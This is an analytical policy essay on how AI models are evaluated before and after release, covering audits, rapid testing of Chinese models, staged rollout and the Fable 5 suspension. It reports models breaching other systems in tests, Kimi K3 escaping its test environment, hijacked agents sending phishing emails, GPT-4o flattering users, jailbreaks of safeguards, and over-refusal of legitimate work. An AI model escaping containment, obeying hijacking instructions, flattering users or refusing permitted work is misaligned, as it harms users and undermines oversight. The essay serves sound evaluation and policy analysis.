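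A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The company, or a contractor it hires, builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and checks that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. In separate testing, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless questions it ought to answer.

The scheme shows that a large country can require checks before public launch and still have a thriving AI industry, which weakens the claim that any such requirement would be ruinous. It shows much less about whether the checks prevent serious harm. The tests concentrate on content, and their first category covers political material that violates "core socialist values". A 90% pass rate is also a very loose standard for dangerous help, since a model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions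 and still pass.

The scheme's political purpose also shows a danger of review before release. As the James Madison Institute points out, the Chinese government can veto which AI products its citizens use and what those products tell them. A review limited to weapons and cyberattacks, with appeal to independent courts, would be much harder to turn into censorship.

The filing rule doesn't apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so it does little for people elsewhere. DeepSeek's app could top the American download chart within a week of R1's release without anyone having reviewed it for American users.

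### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 will require the largest frontier developers to commission annual independent compliance audits from 2028. It does not require anyone to clear individual models before release, so it does not delay launches.

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups the Illinois law with those of California and New York, all of which concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law is relevant here because of its audit. The audit addresses the third premise, that a company's own account is not enough, and avoids most of the objection to the fourth.

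It does little about the second. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 about ten weeks apart, so several generations of models could be released between two audits. If a company skipped a test before launching a model in January, an auditor might not discover this until December, after hundreds of millions of people had used the model. The prospect of an audit may still deter the company from skipping the test, but less so if the company thinks being first to market is worth a bad summary.

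The law may also never take effect. In June, members of the House released a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Auditing twice a year would halve the longest wait for an audit, but a model can reach most of its users in a week.

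### Standing access, from training onwards

All these schemes time their reviews by a model's release or by the calendar. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wants outside testing to begin during training, and argues that public release is no longer the decisive moment. A developer's own staff and agents may use a powerful model for weeks before anyone outside sees it.

The events of 2026 support Hobbhahn's argument. Nolan reported that Meta in August became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems in a test, after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and a similar case at Anthropic. A review scheduled for the last 30 days before release could have come too late to prevent any of these breaches. The groups that wrote to the Senate similarly asked that models be examined before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

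The alternative is standing access, in which assessors work with a developer continuously. They could test checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and advise on whether the next stage is safe to begin. They could also check the test environment, the precaution that would have helped in the Hugging Face case. Before employees start using the model on the company's own systems, assessors could examine its behaviour and how the company monitors it. By launch, they would have their contract, software and reference scores ready, and would need to check only what had changed in the final version.

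Even someone who disagrees with Hobbhahn about release would value that last advantage. In an ordinary evaluation, evaluators spend much of the time getting access and adapting tests. Standing access lets them do this work when no launch is pending, which reduces *T* in the comparison above without shortening the evaluation.

METR's assessments of risks inside AI companies are the nearest existing example, but they were periodic exercises lasting two or three months, and METR had no permanent place in the companies. A fuller model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant and moves them from time to time so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. AI assessors who spent years in one company's office would need a similar rule, and protection if they published something the company disliked.

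A checkpoint from partway through training may lack abilities the model will gain later, and it doesn't yet have the final safeguards, so a clean result in March is weak evidence about the product released in June. Testing checkpoints would also give outsiders prolonged access to companies' most valuable secrets, which is harder for companies to accept than a few weeks of API access.

Hobbhahn's argument is strongest for models that act on their own and for theft of the weights, since both can happen while a model is still private. It is weaker for harmful advice and misuse by strangers, because public release gives hundreds of millions of people access. If the weights are open, the developer also can't take them back after release. Standing access would make the final check faster and better informed in these cases, but the check would still have to happen before launch.

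It would also take more people than the US government now employs for the purpose. Five resident assessors at each of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment would make a staff of 30. If each cost $400,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, the total would be $12 million a year, more than the budget of the US government's model-testing centre.

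## Fast evaluation after release

Outside evaluators who get no access before release can still start testing on the day the public gets access. Rapid-response evaluation is outside evaluation that begins at or soon after release and produces a published result within days or a few weeks. Unlike review before release, it can't protect the first users, but evaluators don't need anyone's permission if the model has open weights or a public API.

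Fast evaluation is especially useful for Chinese models, because their developers seldom publish safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by launch day. The companies may have tested more models privately, but people deciding whether to use a model can't see those results.

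A rapid-response evaluation starts with a question about one model, such as whether a bank's software supplier should stop using it, so it should end in a judgement as well as a score. Routine benchmarking can be just as quick and often uses the same tests, but a benchmarking company runs a fixed set of tests on each model and publishes a ranking.

### What evaluators need beforehand

A week after launch is too little time to design a good test, so fast evaluators rely on tests they already have. UK AISI, for instance, keeps a suite of 95 narrow hacking tasks at four difficulty levels, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

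Old tests work well on a new model that resembles an earlier one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Evaluators therefore had some months to build tests of roughly the right difficulty. They have less time now than they did through most of 2025, when the gap was six to ten months.

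Evaluators also need a way to run the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the centre downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers rather than Z.ai's. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private evaluator Irregular, puts the model's size at 750 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

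Even when the model runs, a wrong setting can make it look weaker than it is. CAISI checked its installation by reproducing two of the scores Z.ai had published. It also found that maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt format that Z.ai supplied. An evaluator in a hurry could easily skip such checks and mistake a setup error for a weakness in the model.

Fast evaluation also requires someone with the authority to publish. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the model's release, but did not publish it until July 17. The report is dated July 8 but includes Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so someone was still editing it on the day of publication. The nine-day delay was modest, but it was longer than the seven days CAISI and UK AISI later took to test and report on a different model.

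### The first tests of DeepSeek R1

People with no government role published the first outside safety results for DeepSeek R1 within two weeks of its release. On January 30, 2025, ten days after the release, researchers at Mondragon University and the University of Seville posted a comparison with OpenAI's o3-mini. They ran 1,260 automatically generated prompts on each model and judged 12% of DeepSeek's answers and 1.2% of OpenAI's unsafe. With that many prompts, the margin of error on the 12% is about two percentage points. But they tested the "70b version", a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The DeepSeek app ran the full R1, which might have done better or worse.

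The next day, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported on R1 itself. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from a public test set and used an automated jailbreak, and the model blocked none of them. The sample is small, but if R1 had blocked even 6% of such requests, the chance of 50 failures in a row would have been less than 5%.

The Cisco test gave less evidence about whether R1 was unusual. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed to block 96% of the same requests and OpenAI's GPT-4o 86%, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26%. A company choosing between R1 and Llama would have learned that it could not rely on either model's safeguards.

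CAISI reached a similar conclusion about jailbreaks eight months later. Its report covered R1, R1-0528 (an update from May 2025) and V3.1. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, but it still responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST. R1's evaluation lag was at most 11 days, though the public waited 253 days for the US government's report.

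The government's report covered much more. In simulated office work, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Some sent phishing emails or stole login details. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* calls the report the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models.

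Testing took only part of the 253 days. CAISI wrote the report in response to the White House's AI Action Plan, which came out on July 23, 2025, 69 days before the report was published. CAISI also compared DeepSeek's models with GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 7. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come before anyone told CAISI to publish such a report, and faster testing would not have removed it.

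### Whether faster reports covered less

CAISI has published reports on five more Chinese models since then. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported on May 1. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot AI launched the model. The GLM-5.3 report came out on September 17, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested the same model.

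| Model | Released | Reported | Lag | Tests | Main finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 253 days | 19 benchmarks, including jailbreaks, agent hijacking and censorship | Behind US models in performance and security | NIST |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 21, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 40 days | Same report | DeepSeek's best model, but behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | NIST |
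| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 days | Eight capability benchmarks, censorship in four languages | A modest improvement on V3.1, heavily censored in Chinese | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | Unclear | Nine capability benchmarks, cost | About eight months behind the US frontier | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 31 days | Nine capability benchmarks, agent hijacking, cyber and biology safeguards | Probably the most capable open-weight model, with mixed safeguards | CAISI |
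| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 days | Two cyber tests | Well below the best US models, above GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 34 days | Cyber capabilities | The most cyber-capable open-weight model | Fasano and colleagues |

The fastest report covered the least, but among the others in the table, slower reports did not consistently cover more. The GLM-5.2 report tested safeguards and hijacking, which the slower Kimi K2 Thinking report left out. The V4 Pro report tested hacking ability but not safeguards, so it hardly counts as a safety evaluation. Coverage seems to have depended at least as much on what CAISI chose to test as on how much time it had.

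The CAISI report on GLM-5.2 is the best example of what a small team can do in about three weeks. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating a malicious purpose. A quick test using only openly malicious requests would have made its safeguards look much better than they were.

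One of the two tests run on Kimi K3 was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of 10 attempts. The strongest American models had finished it in six or seven. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, since one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is better evidence, and Kimi K3's average of 17 was also well below the leading models' 28.5.

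UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary and said they had run only selected cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 but did not plan to release the weights until July 27, so the institutes could not yet download the model and run it on their own machines, as CAISI had done with GLM-5.2. Running private tests on somebody else's servers can also reveal the questions to the server's operator.

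The narrow focus was still sensible, because users can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are released. Findings about capability still apply to those modified copies, unlike the results of refusal tests. The institutes also published four days before the planned release of the weights, when Moonshot could still have decided to withhold them.

Leaving out biology is harder to defend, because once a model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw its ability to help with a pathogen any more than its ability to help with hacking. The tests also looked at how well Kimi K3 attacked a system when told to, which doesn't show what it might do unasked. In August, during another party's tests, the model escaped from its test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter by Representative Ro Khanna for the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026).

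### The two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out

Evaluators had a better opportunity with GLM-5.3. When Z.ai launched the model on August 14, it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). An evaluation as fast as the one of Kimi K3 could have come out a week before the weights, but CAISI's report came out about 20 days after them.

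Later tests suggest that an early warning would have been useful. Fasano and colleagues published results 46 days after launch showing that simple attacks defeated the model's safeguards in 64–100% of attempts. A month later, the private evaluator Irregular reported that the model had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

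Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on October 30, 77 days after the launch. It found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The finding came too late to influence the release, but it could still help defenders prepare.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment within 72 hours of a major model's release, covering weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking (Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026)). Automated tests could score both weaknesses in that time if the tests are ready and the model runs properly on the first day. A judgement about national security is much less realistic, since CAISI and UK AISI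 needed a week for two tests. A hasty finding of low risk could also be worse than no finding if companies relied on it.

A dated bulletin with a few scores, followed by a fuller report some weeks later, would meet the need for both speed and detail. The fuller report matters because standard tests won't reveal some faults. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. One possible example is a hidden trigger, which could also be present in an American model.

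### What CAISI may publish

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on June 26 about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He acknowledged the need to protect sensitive information but asked them to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that the findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

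Khanna, a Democrat, complained to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda. The letter, from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, also cited reports that officials had blocked some model assessments and that CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies. Khanna asked for an explanation by September 1.

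Neither letter quotes the order, so the best evidence of what it covered is what CAISI published afterwards. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out after June 9, so either the order never covered Chinese models or officials soon made exceptions for them. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes only one evaluation devoted to American models, a joint test with the British from before June 2025, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The order may have prevented new reports on American models, but the gap in the list began before the order.

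Some American results evidently became public despite the order. The report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, includes ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their capabilities. The scores are useful findings about the American models, although the report includes them only as comparisons.

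The history of the missing censorship results is also more complicated than Khanna's letter suggests. CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking included censorship results, but its V4 Pro report had none on May 1, more than a month before news of the order. Officials might have changed the policy earlier, or CAISI might have dropped those tests for lack of time. Under the AI Action Plan, the centre is to publish such evaluations "as appropriate", so officials can choose whether to publish them.

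In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story that said the centre had stopped publishing its research. That statement was therefore overstated for Chinese models but fairly accurate for American ones.

### Who the evaluators answer to

In April, the administration removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, took over as acting director.

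Around the time Burns left, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. Budd addressed the June letter to them. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information.

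The White House asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, according to ABC News. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

Both could happen. Lutnick already oversaw the centre as a member of the president's cabinet, so it was never independent of the administration. But an informal reporting line makes it harder to find out who delayed or changed a report. A public rule would help more than placing the centre under a particular office. For example, the centre could commit to publishing a first result on every model above a stated capability level by a fixed date, whoever made the model and whatever the result.

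### A government testing its rival's models

The American government also has a stake in how Chinese models perform. When CAISI published its DeepSeek report, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices. An evaluator whose superiors want a particular result might choose tests that produce it.

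Comparing R1 with the four American models in the DeepSeek report favors the American side, because all four came out after R1, three of them more than six months after. V3.1 is the fairer comparison for performance because it was released the same month as GPT-5, and it was also behind on almost every benchmark.

Other findings did not suit Lutnick's message, so if anyone adjusted the results for political effect, they did it inconsistently. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing its finding about DeepSeek the year before. It also reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other open-weight models, and that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English.

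CAISI also chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results. This protects against picking unfavourable scores afterwards, but not against choosing a slanted set of benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks makes a large difference. On the ones DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models about two months old, but on CAISI's it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

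The larger gap comes partly from tests that CAISI keeps private. These tests are harder to game because developers can't train their models on the questions, but outsiders can't check them. UK AISI's work provides a partial check, because Britain has less at stake in the contest between American and Chinese companies. It estimates that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind, somewhat less than CAISI's estimate of eight, but its figure covers only hacking. Both institutes found that the Chinese models were behind by months, not years.

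Anthropic has a more direct interest in GLM-5.3, which competes with its own products. Fasano and colleagues reported that the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against safeguarded Claude models, which is the result Anthropic would want. Their work is still external evaluation, since Anthropic did not develop GLM-5.3. Irregular and Japan's institute confirmed that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking for an open model, but they did not settle how its safeguards compare with Claude's. An evaluator without a competing product should repeat that comparison.

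Selective publication is a more serious problem than any of these figures. CAISI publishes detailed reports on where Chinese models fall short, but the government publishes nothing comparable about American models, which far more Americans use. Even if every number is accurate, readers will still get a misleading idea of which models are risky.

### The number of models evaluators can cover

CAISI published six reports on eight Chinese models in the year to September 2026. The nine companies in SemiAnalysis' count released at least 150 models a year on average, though many were small or close variants of one another. Evaluators don't need to test all of them, but someone has to decide quickly which ones matter enough to test.

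The centre's $10 million budget also has to cover its work on standards and guidance. At the $400,000 a person assumed above for resident assessors, the whole budget would pay for 25 people. UK AISI has roughly $80 million a year, and in 2025 it said it had more than 100 technical staff. For the joint report on Kimi K3, the centre could use UK AISI's tests and staff, which may be one reason the report took only a week.

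Private companies add some testing capacity. After GLM-5.2 came out, the security firm Semgrep tested how well it could find a common flaw that lets users see other people's data. The model scored 39% on a measure that accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, ahead of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Code at 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own system scored 53–61%, but eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that this system used a workflow built for the task, so the comparison was not purely between models. In a test by another firm, Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security challenges. Such tests help a company decide whether the model is good at security work, but they provide little evidence about whether it would help a criminal.

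Evaluators could also divide the work better. CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's institute all published tests of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities within 11 weeks of its launch. Some repetition is valuable, particularly because two of the four have a stake in the result. But if one of them had tested the model's knowledge of pathogens instead, the public would have learned more from the same amount of work.

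## Staged rollout and withdrawal of a model

If everyone gets a model on the first day, even a fast evaluation comes too late for most users. Staged rollout means releasing the model to successively larger or less vetted groups and deciding after each stage whether to continue. This gives testers time to find problems while fewer people are exposed. Withdrawal means taking a released model out of use, by the developer's choice or on a government's order. A staged rollout only slows the launch if the developer would never stop it or withdraw the model.

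### Three ways to divide a release

A developer can stage a release by giving the new version to a small random share of users, say 1%, and comparing them with everyone else. Software companies call this an A/B test. Because the group resembles the whole user base, the ordinary problems its members run into should be typical of all users. But the group will include few skilled attackers, and most people in it won't know they have a new version.

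A developer can stage a release by first giving the model to vetted organisations, such as the trusted partners under the US executive order. This keeps the model away from most people who would misuse it and lets those organisations prepare for its wider release. However, the developer learns little about what attackers will do, because most of them don't have access yet.

In the third form of staging, a few people get the model with weak safeguards, and the public gets the same model with strong ones. Anyone who gets past the strong safeguards in effect has the same access as the restricted group.

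### When a stage protects anyone

A rollout stage gives a developer useful warning only if the harm shows up during that stage, someone is looking for it, and the developer will stop the rollout if they find it.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the first two conditions interact. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000, and the developer tries it on 500,000 people, harming about five. If each has a 10% chance of reporting the harm, there is a 61% chance that the developer receives no reports. A trial on 5 million people would cut that chance to under 1%, but would harm about 50 people. If the developer instead kept the smaller trial and searched well enough to notice half the cases, the chance of missing the harm would fall to about 8%. Searching harder is therefore a much better way to improve a trial than enlarging it. As the rule of three implies for tests,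 a stage without reported problems only sets an upper limit on how common a problem can be.

Outsiders can hardly check the third condition in advance. By the time a stage begins, the developer has usually spent a lot on the model and may have announced a launch date. Developers could help by writing down beforehand which results would end the rollout.

### GPT-2, released one size at a time

OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, is the standard example of staged release. OpenAI was concerned about misuse, so in February 2019 it released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million weights in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the intervals allowed time to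 analyse risks and benefits as model sizes increased.

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by model size, which fits none of the three forms exactly. But it also gave a vetted group of four research organisations early access to the full version. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from each size. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and the small last increase made OpenAI more inclined to release the full version. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause.

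Someone was therefore looking for harm, and OpenAI was at least prepared to stop, since it had said in August that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan. It is less certain that any harm would have been detected. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse after nine months, but machine-written propaganda is hard to recognise, and the company acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

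Other developers weakened the scheme further. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he would release his own copy in defiance of OpenAI's approach. Others had released larger models by November, but OpenAI still completed its staged release, partly to give future developers a complete example. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual approach but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

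### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, so that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company had first tested the update on a small share of users, but the trial did not prevent the release.

For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on users. People preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going.

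OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and its other tests generally looked good. It launched the model because the trial users liked it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company later attributed the flattery to several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

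The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. OpenAI found that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The update was therefore fully in place for about four days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the exposure was between about 290 million and 2 billion user-days, depending on how many days a week each person used it.

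The model's harmful flattery was present throughout the trial, but OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the model, and people like flattery. A larger trial would probably have strengthened the case for launching. The trial lacked a measure that counted flattery as a fault, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI said the rollback had returned users to a version with more balanced responses, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this was the late-March version, which Sam Altman had also called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The late-March version remained a default, used by hundreds of millions of people, until less validating models replaced it later in the year.

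The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The cases don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises. HH was online so briefly that most of the cases probably involved other versions. This suggests that the rollback fixed the most conspicuous problem but left a slower one in place.

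OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, announce even minor updates along with their known limitations, and sometimes run an "alpha" phase for volunteers who want to give feedback. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when trial results looked good. This last change matters most, because OpenAI's own staff had noticed the problem in time but nobody was required to act on their warning. The alpha phase could help too, since people who know they are testing a new version are more likely to complain than people who receive it without being told.

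### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access to vetted partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the programme began with 12 technology and financial companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, and soon added about 40 American software companies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives priority to companies critical to the internet and to people who maintain open-source software, according to its announcement *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

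The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. A stage like this can protect people even if no harm shows up during it, provided defenders use the time. By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a month, according to Anthropic's figures in InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*. Scans of over 1,000 open-source projects turned up 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them serious. These figures count flaws found, and users are safer only after someone has written a fix and they have installed it.

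Vetting also became harder as the group grew. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and officials approved it. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan's source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked. But the episode damaged trust, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

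### Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards

That release came 63 days after the Mythos announcement, on June 9. Claude Fable 5 went to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests or answers and block them.

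Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should get answers only to requests in this margin, which are still some way from anything dangerous. As a result, the model also refuses some legitimate work.

The model was tested extensively before launch. According to SC Media, a security trade publication, a public contest drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced two narrow jailbreaks on simple tasks but no universal jailbreak (a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful help). The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which cites Anthropic's model documentation. Anthropic counted this as progress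 towards a universal jailbreak and said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

Anthropic therefore relied partly on monitoring users. Customers had to let the company keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days so it could detect attacks spread over many requests. This helps meet the second condition, that someone is looking, but it is unpopular. Microsoft removed Fable 5 from its internal Copilot tools because the rule conflicted with its own policy of retaining no data. In September, Anthropic's next version, Fable 5.1, still came with extra rules on retention, safety review and access, although AWS (2026) announced a system that would let eligible customers keep the data in a cloud environment they control.

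### The suspension of Fable 5

Shortly after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

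On Friday, June 12, the government phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' source at the company. Anthropic did not do so. At 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national without a licence. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

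The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it removed both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script querying Fable 5 about once a minute. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) records that the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

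On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Users soon complained that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

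The government's testers at CAISI evaluated both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had led the government to act. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not published its own report on Fable 5, so outsiders can't see how much the new classifier helped.

### What each side said

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and officials imposed the controls reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

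Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), when a member asked whether Kessler's bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It called the directive a misunderstanding and disagreed that such a finding justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

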